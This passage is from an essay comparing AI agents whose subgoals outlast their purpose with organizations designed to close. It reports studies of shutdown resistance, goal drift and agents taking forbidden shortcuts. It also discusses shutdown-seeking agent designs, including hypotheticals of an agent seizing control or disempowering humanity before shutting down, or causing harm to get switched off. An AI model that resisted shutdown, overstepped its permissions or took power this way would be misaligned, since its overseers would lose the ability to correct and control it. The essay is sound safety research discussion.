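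*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) supports the same explanation. It reports that language models wrongly treat their own earlier responses as examples to follow, and that they do this more when the context is longer, even in identical situations.

The fund experiment differs from the cases in earlier sections because the terminal goal was still in force after the temporary goal had served its purpose, and it determined what the agent should do next. The March of Dimes, by contrast, had to find its next goal itself.

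### Newer models and old holdings

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They reversed the order of the goals, so the agent first minimized emissions and then maximized profit. The newer models consistently identified the new goal after the switch, and most then drifted very little, with Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the main exceptions.

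The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. The researchers let GPT-4o mini play the first phase and the next ten steps, then handed its record to another model. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. The other models generally put new money into the right stocks but, like Haiku earlier, failed to sell the old ones.

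One possible reason is that these models are biased toward green investments. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) names agreement with a model's values as one of three likely factors in drift, along with pressure and accumulated context. But the stocks Haiku failed to sell were the high-emission ones, so this bias can't explain both results.

Unclear instructions explain some of these failures. In a related test, GPT-5-mini often failed to follow its goal until the prompt specified that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held. It then followed the goal perfectly. Most of the other models improved only slightly or not at all, so the wording was probably not their main problem.

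Menon and colleagues also changed the terminal goal. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that writes out its reasoning before acting usually switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

The edit left no trace in the context, so this result does not show that the agent kept pursuing a goal it knew had been withdrawn. The model saw an instruction to minimize emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which it had apparently ignored that instruction. It may have copied the pattern, or it may have inferred that the instruction was not meant seriously. A fairer test of withdrawal would tell the model that its goal had changed.

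*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a test in which the user did announce the change. In 35 conversations across seven models, the user set a rule and later revoked or updated it, and a model wrongly enforced the old rule only once. When the researchers inserted an out-of-date list of active rules into the context, the models enforced the old rule in 26 of the 35 cases. With a corrected list, they never did. This is Yudkowsky's case of a subgoal that persists because it was not updated after the goal changed, and it is the easiest kind of persistence to fix.

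Out-of-date notes matter because agents on long tasks routinely replace old context with summaries. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed agents that built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, summarizing their context several times along the way. Another language model, acting as reviewer, found that none of the agents drifted from the goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the work, while its adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Most of the departures from the plan were for additions to the game that had been approved later. An agent that treats its plan only as a means should behave this way, but the study did not test what agents do when their goal is taken away.

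Other benchmarks do change the agent's goal. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has 315 customer-service tasks in which the user's goal shifts partway through, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest of the models tested. *SWE-Shift* (2026) includes authorized goal changes in programming tasks. Both give the agent something else to do, so they measure how well it adapts to a new goal, but not whether it can stop.

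### Measuring instrumental convergence directly

Other researchers have studied how readily language models pursue convergent subgoals in the first place. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios in six categories, including deception, self-replication and avoiding monitoring. A second model judges whether each response proposes or endorses such a strategy.

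The result depends heavily on the prompt. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short instruction to the end of each scenario. When the instruction was to put uninterrupted completion of the objective first, the judge found instrumental strategies in 81.69% of responses from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When the instruction was to be transparent and accept human overrides, the rate was 2.82%. For a version of the model not trained to follow instructions, the rate fell less, from 60.00% to 25.35%.

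A few sentences can almost remove this tendency, so it is more like Bostrom's example of filing taxes than like hunger. But this sensitivity to wording also means that an operator who carelessly tells an agent to finish at all costs may get a lot of instrumental behavior. The scenarios ask only for a single written response, so they can't show what an agent does after a task ends.

Training also affects the rate. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports results on the same benchmark for 16 saved versions of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The rate was 25.0% before preference training, 38.2% after it, 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end.

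This result bears on Turner's argument that training agents to complete tasks will teach them to seek power for its own sake. The score fell during most of the training that rewarded correct answers. The evidence is limited, because Turner had in mind tasks that offer chances to gain money or influence, and checkable problems offer few. The two judge models also agreed on only 55% of responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues add that a high score doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

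In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied what agents did, rather than what they wrote, in seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent could take some from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models did each task three times under eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

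| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 4 of 210 |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 of 210 |
| Permitted, useful | Works | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted, useless | Works | 1 of 210 |

The last two rows are the most relevant here. Agents almost never took extra credits or access when the shortcut was useless. If they wanted these for their own sake, they should have taken them when the rules allowed it, whether or not the task required them. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference to how often they took the shortcut, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

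But these agents had no chance to form a habit, because the shortcut was useless from the start. A better test of persistence would let an agent use a permitted shortcut for thirty tasks and then make it useless on the thirty-first, much as surplus keys were useless in the maze of keys and chests.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a similar maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and a useless key lay on one, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

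Nothing earlier in the context had rewarded picking up keys, so the agent was not copying its own past actions. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. It may also have misread the task. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, so a cautious player might pick up a key in case it was needed. When two paths are equally short, doing so adds no steps. The wrong moves are therefore better evidence of a pull toward keys than the choice between equal paths, but they don't show that the model values having keys.

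### After the task is done

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models resist shutdown while a task is unfinished. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) traced this behavior to instructions that did not make clear whether the task or the shutdown took priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried asking the models to shut down after they had finished their task. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. If these models strongly valued staying on for its own sake, finishing the task should not have made them so willing to stop.

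A critic commenting on the post argued that unclear instructions were the wrong explanation for the resistance to shutdown. In the critic's view, a model that resists because shutdown would interrupt its task is already reasoning as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and clearer instructions merely outweigh that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that it matters a great deal whether a goal comes from the prompt or persists across contexts, because an operator can rewrite a prompt. The critic seems right that the reasoning is instrumental, but both sides should expect a model to accept shutdown once its task is over. The result is evidence against a third view, that these models have a strong survival drive independent of any task.

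These runs are weaker evidence about whether an agent will stop when nobody asks it to, because shutting down was the model's latest instruction and the models are very good at following instructions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the term "termination miss" for an agent that gives its final answer and then continues to reason or use tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes endless loops that occur when the cycle that feeds results back to the model has no limit on turns, time or spending. Such a loop can occur without a goal that has outlived its purpose, because the surrounding program keeps requesting a next action and the model keeps supplying one.

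*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents in which a checker rejects results that already satisfy the task. The paper attributes this to the checker giving too much weight to its subgoal of admitting only answers beyond doubt. This resembles entrenchment, but the checker may simply be following its instructions too literally.

### Telling the explanations apart

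An agent that keeps pursuing a subgoal after the subgoal's purpose has ended may value it for its own sake, may be copying earlier text, or may have misread its instructions. Its actions are often consistent with all three explanations. The UK AI Security Institute notes that even behavior that seems concerning is often compatible with conflicting instructions or misunderstandings. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, recommends that investigators begin by listing possible causes. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn that contrived test environments can make the cause harder to find.

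Three changes to the fund simulation, preferably made one at a time, could separate the explanations. The first is to make the old routine stop serving the old subgoal, for example by making other stocks profitable instead of the ones the agent used to buy. The second is to tell the agent in the instructions that the temporary goal is over and what to do with every old holding. The third is to replace the record of the agent's past actions with a short list of its current holdings.

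| Explanation | Old routine stops serving the subgoal | Instructions spell out the ending | Short list replaces the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the subgoal for itself | Finds a new way to serve it | May persist, even at a cost | Persists if the value came from training |
| Copies earlier text | Repeats the old routine | May persist | Stops |
| Misreads the instructions | Finds a new way to serve it | Stops | Persists |

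The first change resembles the passable wall in the *CoinRun* experiment. It is useful because an agent that wants profit should look for the new profitable stocks, while one copying its past actions should keep buying the old ones. No single change is enough, because clear instructions can also override a habit or a weak preference. The causes may also occur together. GPT-5-mini's failures seem to have come mostly from the wording, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku kept its old stocks despite an explicit instruction to sell them.

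Recent models often suspect that they are in a test, which can distort any of these results. In a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with shutdown at once, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they could not detect suspicion that a model didn't express. An agent that thinks it is being tested might stop promptly to make a good impression, or keep going because it thinks the puzzle requires persistence.

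A company could avoid much of this problem by studying real work, because the agent would have less reason to suspect a test if the cancellation were real. Customers often cancel projects, and some projects finish early. The company could randomly vary whether the agent gets a plain notice that the project is over, or whether it keeps its full record or only a summary, then compare how much unnecessary work it does afterward.

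## Organizations built with an end date

The founders of some organizations write an end into the law, treaty or plan that governs them. These organizations are the nearest human counterpart to an agent whose goal includes its own shutdown. Some must close on a set date, others when their work is complete or their money runs out, and this choice explains much of what happens to them later.

### Reversing the default

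Most public agencies continue until someone gathers enough votes to close them. Under a sunset law, an agency expires on a set date unless its supporters gather enough votes to keep it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. About three dozen states had one by the early 1980s, though several later repealed or suspended theirs.

Texas has used the method since 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025), the legislature typically renews an agency for another 12 years. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7%) and abolished another 54 while moving or merging their work (9%). Renewal is the usual result, but these percentages understate the risk to an agency that could close, because many reviews cannot end in abolition. According to the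 commission, nine of the 12 bodies under review in 2024–25 were exempt from abolition.

In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by not passing a bill to continue it. Another department took over the lottery, so Texans can still buy tickets. When no other department takes over an abolished agency's work, the agency may continue operating for up to a year to wind down, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021).

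The reversed default also gives power to anyone who can block a bill. In 2017, after a dispute about other legislation, the legislature adjourned without renewing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. Special interests can easily use the sunset process to make government bigger if legislators are afraid to let the bill fail, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that favors smaller government, complains that they have done so.

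Six European governments founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952 under a treaty with a fifty-year term, and the Community ended on schedule in July 2002. The European Union carried on its work, and about €1.6 billion in leftover money went into a fund that still makes grants for coal and steel research. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted international organizations and found that such endings are rare.

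### An agency that closed a year early

In the 1980s hundreds of American savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", became insolvent. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to close them, protect their depositors and sell their assets. The corporation was to end on December 31, 1996. In 1993 Congress moved the date up to December 31, 1995, and the corporation shut down on that date. It had closed 747 thrifts with $402 billion in assets, of which about $8 billion remained unsold, according to *Financial Audit* (1996), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

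Congress shortened the corporation's life while giving it more to do. At first, the corporation was to take on only thrifts that failed by August 1992. Congress extended that period twice, and the corporation accepted new failures until June 1995, six months before it closed. An organization that takes new cases so close to its end is bound to leave some unfinished. Congress also made it harder to finish on time by putting a deadline on the corporation's funding. It provided $25 billion in December 1991 but let the corporation commit the money only until the following April, and did not release the rest until December 1993.

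Most of the staff who might have resisted closing had never had permanent jobs. In *The Statutory Transition of the Remaining Operations of the Resolution Trust Corporation*, Ricki Helfer (1995) told the Senate how managers had prepared. She chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and was to take over the remaining work. The Resolution Trust Corporation had shrunk from 8,500 employees in early 1992 to about 5,200 in April 1995. Three-quarters of those 5,200 held temporary appointments, which managers could let lapse to reduce the staff. The other 1,300 had a right to jobs at the FDIC, even though it was cutting its own workforce.

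The approaching end date did have a drawback, because an organization about to close has little reason to learn things that will only help somebody else. Auditors had urged the corporation to find out which ways of selling property brought in the most money. GAO's *Resolution Trust Corporation* (1995) reports that officials declined because the study would probably cost more than $50,000, and it could take 130 days just to award the contract. They considered this a poor investment for an agency about to close. But the corporation still had about $25 billion in assets at the end of 1994, and the FDIC was going to inherit the ones that were hardest to sell.

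The FDIC expected to inherit about 300 unfinished thrift closures, 700 active contracts and some properties contaminated with hazardous materials. The assets and debts went into the FSLIC Resolution Fund, which already held those of an earlier, bankrupt insurance fund. The U.S. Code's *Title 12 Banks and Banking* requires the FDIC to dissolve the fund once it has paid every debt and sold every asset, but sets no date. GAO was still auditing the fund's accounts for 2025, thirty years after the agency closed. This is a very mild form of persistence, since the fund is only a set of accounts that the FDIC administers. The case shows how an organization can close on time by leaving its slowest work to a successor with no deadline.

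### The Yugoslavia tribunal and what followed it

The United Nations Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, during the war. The tribunal was temporary but had no closing date. In 2003 the Council endorsed a completion plan that tied the tribunal's closure to stages of its work. The tribunal was to finish its investigations by the end of 2004, its first trials by the end of 2008 and everything else in 2010. It closed in December 2017, seven years late.

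Fugitives caused much of the delay. Serbian authorities arrested Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, in 2008, and his general, Ratko Mladić, in 2011. If the tribunal had closed on time with no successor, Mladić could have escaped trial by staying hidden for a few more years. An announced end date gives an organization's opponents a reason to wait. The Council removed that reason in December 2010 by creating the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, which could try the remaining fugitives from this tribunal and the similar one for Rwanda.

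The tribunal's presidents repeatedly told the Council that experienced employees were leaving for more secure jobs and that this was slowing the trials. The prospect of closing therefore led staff to leave, which helped to delay the closing.

The resolution that created the Mechanism called for a "small, temporary and efficient structure" that would shrink over time, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). After an initial four years, the Mechanism continues for two years at a time unless the Council decides otherwise. This default is the opposite of the Texas rule, and a good argument for it is that Russia could close the Mechanism with a single veto if renewal required a vote. Russia has long criticized the Mechanism and wants a deadline for handing over its work.

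Some duties of the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT) will last as long as the people concerned are alive. It supervises prisoners' sentences and protects about 3,200 victims and witnesses, as the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council* (2025) reports. It also keeps the archives and helps national prosecutors. Its chief prosecutor, Serge Brammertz, said that more than 2,000 suspects from the former Yugoslavia had yet to be investigated, according to FENA's *IRMCT Prosecutor Brammertz* (2026). National authorities are responsible for investigating them, so this is a reason to help those authorities, but not necessarily to have a separate international body.

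In February 2026 the UN's internal auditors found that the Mechanism's mandate was still relevant, but that the Mechanism had no overall plan for finishing its work, which could keep it running longer than was justified. Its president, Graciela Gatti Santana, had already supported moving the archives and some of its help for national prosecutors to the UN Secretariat. These functions are among the best reasons for keeping the Mechanism, so her support for moving them is some evidence against the idea that its leaders simply want it to survive. The United Nations' *Security Council Weighs Future of International Criminal Tribunals Mechanism* describes members as still divided in June 2026 between closing it and continuing its support for national authorities.

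### Foundations that spend everything

Most large foundations invest their money and give away the returns, so they can last indefinitely. A spend-down foundation also gives away the capital. Julius Rosenwald, who made a fortune at the retailer Sears, distrusted permanent endowments and told his trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932. The Rosenwald Fund, which had helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the South, closed in 1948, nine years before its deadline and while Southern schools were still segregated.

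The Atlantic Philanthropies is the largest foundation to have deliberately spent its whole endowment and closed. Chuck Feeney, a duty-free retailer, founded it in 1982 and wanted to give his wealth away during his lifetime. Its board decided to spend everything in 2002. The foundation made its last grants in 2016, spent the next four years supervising grants and winding up, and closed in September 2020, having given away about $8 billion. Some of the last money went to a fellowship program for people working on inequality, which received enough to outlive the foundation by many years.

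The Gates Foundation plans to do the same on a much larger scale. It originally planned to close twenty years after the deaths of its founders. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would instead spend about $200 billion over twenty years and close on December 31, 2045. The foundation is also one of the main funders of the campaign to eradicate polio, which will have to find other funding if it still needs money in 2046.

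A foundation whose goal is to spend all its money by a set date can always meet that goal, even if it can't be sure of ending polio or inequality by then. This makes closing easier, since nobody has to prove that a problem is solved. But spending everything is very little evidence that the money did any good, and trustees who are behind schedule may be tempted to make large, hasty grants just to finish on time.

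### Closing with the work unfinished

President Donald Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His order included a temporary organization set to end on July 4, 2026. Elon Musk, who led the effort at first, had talked of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending. DOGE's website claimed savings of about $214 billion, which journalists could not verify. Total federal spending rose in 2025.

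In November 2025, eight months before the deadline, the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. Kupor's office had taken over many of its functions, and some of its staff had moved to other government jobs. The order that set the deadline had also renamed an existing technology office the US DOGE Service and gave it no closing date. The temporary part ended early because it had lost its leader and political support, so the deadline made little difference.

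UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV, began work in 1996 without an end date and still has supporters. In September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed closing it by the end of 2026, in one sentence of a 45-page reform plan. Health Policy Watch's *With Future of UNAIDS in Question, Top Official Says ‘Very Difficult’* reports that the proposal surprised the program's own board. The board's bureau responded in a statement from UNAIDS (2025) that the proposal was not binding and that the decision belonged to the governing bodies.

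On October 26, 2026, the UNAIDS board rejected closure, unanimously according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). UNAIDS will instead become a smaller "hub" and leave most technical work to the UN agencies that sponsor it. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that it had already cut its staff from 608 to 294. The board's decision then had to go to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which was scheduled to decide in November, according to the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026).

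The UN wanted to close UNAIDS because it was short of money. About 1.3 million people acquired HIV in 2024, so the work was not finished and the vote is poor evidence of goal displacement. A better test may come soon, because the UN's strategy aims to end AIDS by 2030 and Devex's *UNAIDS board launches new process for transition amid sunset calls* mentions discussion of closing the secretariat by that year. If the board sets conditions for closing and keeps to them, it will be acting as the smallpox campaign did with its two-year rule.

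| Organization | Planned end | Actual end | Who could close it | State of the work | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community | July 2002 | July 2002 | Member governments | Continued by the EU | Research fund |
| Resolution Trust Corporation | End of 1996, then 1995 | End of 1995 | Congress | About 98% of assets gone | $8 billion in assets, legal claims |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | 2010 | December 2017 | Security Council | Nearly finished | Appeals, prisoners, witnesses, archives |
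| Atlantic Philanthropies | By 2020 | September 2020 | Its own board | Money all spent | Fellowship program |
| Gates Foundation | End of 2045 | Still open | Its own board | Unfinished | – |
| DOGE's temporary organization | July 2026 | By November 2025 | The president | Far short of its target | Permanent DOGE Service |
| UNAIDS | End of 2026 (proposal only) | Still open | Economic and Social Council | Unfinished | – |

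Of the organizations that have closed, those with a fixed end date closed on time or early, while the tribunal, which had to finish its cases, closed seven years late. But founders may set fixed dates for organizations whose work is easy to hand over, so the dates may not fully explain the difference. In most of these cases, somebody outside the organization could close it. The foundations were exceptions, but each had a living donor who wanted it to close.

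### What an organization needs in order to close

Even an organization that doesn't aim to continue has instrumental goals. It needs money to pay its last bills, people who will stay to the end, and a successor for any duty that outlasts it. Meeting these needs makes an orderly closing possible but can also delay it.

An organization that is closing may not know how much money to keep for its last bills. The Resolution Trust Corporation had to set aside reserves for lawsuits, a weaker economy and the cost of cleaning up polluted land. Because another claim could always turn up, the people in charge could keep increasing the reserve indefinitely, much like an agent that keeps counting its paperclips. One remedy is to set a deadline for creditors to file claims, as courts do in bankruptcies. Another is to ensure that nobody benefits from an oversized reserve. Helfer told the Senate that any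 leftover money would return to the Treasury.

Keeping staff is harder, because the best people can usually find other jobs first. The Resolution Trust Corporation offered its permanent staff jobs at the FDIC, and Freedom to Marry promised its employees several months' pay. The way an organization pays its staff also affects how they close it down. Suppose the bridge association needs its clerk to settle its affairs, which would take two months of efficient work. If it pays $3,000 a month, the clerk earns $6,000 by working quickly and $18,000 by taking six months. If it pays a flat $9,000 on the day it closes, the clerk has no reason to delay, but might skip jobs that nobody will check, such as sorting the archive.

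An organization can close years sooner if a successor is willing to take over its remaining work. The FDIC already had a system for dealing with failed banks, and Congress ordered it to accept the thrifts. The Yugoslavia tribunal had no obvious successor, so the Security Council had to create one, and Council members are now arguing about who should take over from it. Choosing a successor before an organization is founded is probably the easiest way to prevent this.

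Of these subgoals, those with no natural stopping point are the most likely to delay closing. An organization can stop protecting a witness when the witness dies, but it can never finish guarding against every possible claim or training a perfect successor. It can also keep accepting new duties, as the Resolution Trust Corporation did when more thrifts failed. The corporation still closed on schedule because Congress was willing to let it leave work unfinished.

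### The state that was supposed to wither away

Marxism made the most ambitious promise of this kind. Friedrich Engels argued in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) that a state exists to let one class hold down another. After workers took power and made the means of production common property, classes would disappear. The state would have nothing left to do and would "wither away". Engels expected people to go on administering production, so part of the government's work would continue without it, as with the Texas lottery.

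Lenin took up the idea in *The State and Revolution*, written in 1917, shortly before his party seized power in Russia. He argued that workers would need a state for a time to suppress the former owners, but that it would begin to wither at once. He also planned to keep officials from acquiring interests of their own. Voters could recall them at any time, they would earn no more than a worker, and their tasks would be simple enough for everyone to take turns.

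The Soviet state grew instead. Stalin told a party congress in 1930 that the way to prepare for the end of the state was to make it as strong as possible, and admitted that this was contradictory. In 1939 he said that the exploiting classes were gone but the state had to remain while hostile capitalist countries surrounded it. The party's 1961 program declared that the Soviet Union had become a "state of the whole people" and promised that a communist society would be largely built by 1980. In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states.

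Defenders of the doctrine blame the circumstances. Foreign armies intervened in the civil war that followed the revolution, Germany invaded in 1941, and the richer countries that were supposed to join the revolution did not. Leon Trotsky, writing in exile in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), also argued that the state failed to wither because Russia was too poor. When there isn't enough bread, he reasoned, people have to queue. When the queue gets long, someone has to appoint a policeman to keep order, and the policeman makes sure to get some bread.

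Critics blame the plan. The anarchist Mikhail Bakunin predicted in 1873 that workers who became rulers would stop being workers and look down on those who still were. Milovan Djilas, a former leader of communist Yugoslavia, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that party officials had become a ruling class through their control of public property. Michels found something similar among the German socialists, but the Soviet officials also had an army and a secret police.

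The defenders' account resembles entrenchment, since the state stays strong to protect a success that its enemies could still undo. The threat was real, as the invasion of 1941 proved. But if protection had been the main reason, the state should have relaxed its control at home as the danger faded, starting with the controls that did least for defense. It was still prosecuting novelists in the 1960s, when it had nuclear weapons and allies along its western border. The party also changed its stated condition for the state to wither away. By its own account, there was no longer any class to suppress, which removed Engels's reason for having a state, but the party gave other reasons for keeping it.

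The critics therefore have the better explanation of why the Soviet state lasted, although the defenders are right that nobody tested the doctrine in the rich, industrial countries that Marx and Engels mainly had in mind. The plan also lacked nearly everything that helped the Resolution Trust Corporation close. It set no date and named no outside body that could enforce one. The party's leaders decided whether the conditions had been met, and they would have lost power by saying yes.

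## Agents whose goal is their own shutdown

The Soviet leaders had strong incentives to keep the state going. Goldstein and Robinson, the philosophers who analyzed entrenchment, propose building AI agents with the opposite incentive. Each agent's only terminal goal would be its own shutdown.

An agent like this would switch itself off at once if it could, which would make it useless, so the proposal puts barriers between the agent and its off switch. For example, people could lock a shutdown button in a safe and open the safe in return for completed tasks. The safe should keep out an agent with ordinary abilities, but not one that has developed a dangerous ability such as hacking. An agent that learns to hack would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal works as a tripwire even if nobody has noticed the new ability.

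Goldstein and Robinson call giving an agent the goal of being shut down "beneficial goal misalignment". Many researchers try to give AI systems human goals, which are hard to write down. Shutdown is easier to describe, for instance as the agent's use of computing power falling below some level. The same goal also suits any kind of work, because people can change the task an agent must complete to be shut down.

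Current models resist shutdown only some of the time. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent seven models shutdown requests at various points during programming tasks. The resistance rate reached 11.7% for one Qwen model on one set of tasks, and no model complied fully in every scenario. Some agents refused even after verifying that the request was authorized, saying their work was unfinished. An agent that worked only in order to be shut down would not have this reason to refuse.

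### What happens to the convergent subgoals

If the agent can reach its off switch, Bostrom's five subgoals lose nearly all their value, because the agent is already almost certain to succeed and more money or computing power can't improve its chances much. Barriers to reaching the switch make some of the subgoals useful again.

Self-preservation disappears even with the barriers in place, because an agent destroyed halfway through its work has still achieved its goal. But this depends on how the goal is worded. If the goal is to press a particular button, the agent has to survive until it can press it, and may resist a power cut.

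Goldstein and Robinson accept that the agent may still seek goal-content integrity, meaning that it may resist losing its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down. They think this is tolerable because people can still switch the agent off. An operator who wants a different goal can then train a new agent, and the old one has no reason to object unless it regards the new one as itself.

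The agent also still has a reason to make itself cleverer while the barriers hold, because a cleverer agent might get past them. Goldstein and Robinson reply that agents with other goals want to be cleverer too, and that this one would use its abilities only to shut down. In a 2023 draft, they also suggest a goal that the agent can satisfy either by never developing the dangerous ability or by shutting down if it does. An agent with this goal has no reason to seek the ability, but it also has no reason to work, because it has already succeeded without the ability and people have nothing to offer it.

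Instead of technological perfection, the agent would seek only tools that help it overcome the barriers to shutdown or complete its assigned task. Resource acquisition is more worrying. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who has developed the proposal further, observes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that an agent that can't yet shut down may gather power, possibly in order to shut down. Designers therefore have to make sure that any dangerous kind of power gives the agent a way to shut down before it has gathered much of that power.

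### What the agent might do first

For Goldstein and Robinson, shutdown differs from other goals mainly because an agent can't do anything after achieving it, whereas an agent that has made a thousand paperclips can keep counting them. Any entrenchment therefore has to happen before the agent shuts down. They add that an agent can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, since anything that has beliefs is still running.

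This removes the doubt about past success that keeps the paperclip agent working, but the agent may still doubt whether its next attempt will work. That doubt hardly matters if it can try again after a failure. But if a failed attempt would let people block its shutdown forever, the agent has a reason to prepare first, and in the worst case to take power away from people before it tries.

Goldstein and Robinson answer that preparing is risky too. Suppose an agent has one chance to press its shutdown button, which works 99% of the time. Taking control of the building first could raise that chance to 99.9%, but there is a 2% risk that people would permanently prevent the agent from shutting down. Its overall chance of success would be 0.98 × 0.999, or about 97.9%, so it should press the button now. People could also respond to an attempted takeover by letting the agent shut down, which would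 make the takeover unnecessary.

Impatience also discourages preparation. With a discount factor of 0.99, one step of preparation lowers the value of a 99.9% chance to about 98.9%, which is slightly worse than pressing at once, even if nobody can interfere. But neither consideration restrains an agent that is very patient and too capable for people to stop. The designers rely on the tripwire to shut such an agent down before it becomes that capable.

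### Staying off

The agent may also want to stay off permanently. One reader of the 2023 draft pointed out that such an agent has a reason to disempower humanity before shutting down, because otherwise somebody might restart it. The risk of failure discourages this plan too, but again only if people have a real chance of stopping the agent.

Goldstein and Robinson expect that an agent whose goal is only temporary shutdown might first set up defenses so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. The danger is greater if the agent has other work to return to, such as making paperclips.

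It may be better to give the agent only the goal of shutting down once, which would be a once-off goal in Yudkowsky's sense. A later restart can't undo its success, so the agent gains nothing by protecting itself while it is off. The operator would have to give it a new goal after any restart, since the old one would already be fulfilled. Training an agent to want exactly this is difficult. Goldstein and Robinson warn that training might instead produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible, which would need people to keep restarting it.

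### Copies and successors

It isn't obvious what counts as shutting down for a program that can run on many computers at once. Another reader of the draft asked what "itself" would mean for a swarm of calls to a language model. Each call ends after producing a small piece of text, while several machines may store copies of the model's weights, including copies altered by further training. A third reader suggested that an agent able to rewrite its own code could replace itself with a program that does nothing.

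Goldstein replied that a generally intelligent agent would have some idea of what counted as itself, and that designers could define shutdown in terms of that idea. For agents that keep a running memory, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to it. But an agent's idea of itself might be too broad. In an example from the published paper, an agent that identifies with all its copies and similar versions might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they were all off.

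An agent might also build other agents to help it earn its shutdown, and those might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson think that the agent would make them safe, because it would have the same worries about its helpers that people have about it. This seems too optimistic. A shutdown-seeking agent cares what its helpers do only while they could interfere with its own shutdown. Once they can't, it has no reason to take even one extra step to make sure that they stop when it does.

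*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) proposes treating a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, but acknowledges that this may be hard to measure. Another possibility is to count only agents that shut down within five minutes of starting, but that leaves little time for useful work.

The reader who asked about swarms also argued that selection would work against the shutdown goal, because versions of the agent that lack it will keep running and users who find it annoying will try to remove it. Goldstein replied that agents would want their successors to seek shutdown too. This reply covers successors an agent designs on purpose, but not those that users modify or that happen to lose the goal in further training.

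### Causing trouble to earn shutdown

An agent that wants to be shut down but can't press its own shutdown button may try to make people press it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warned in *Corrigibility* that such an agent might deliberately do harm, since people install these buttons to stop harmful behavior. People should usually switch off a dangerous agent, and this agent would be relying on them to do so.

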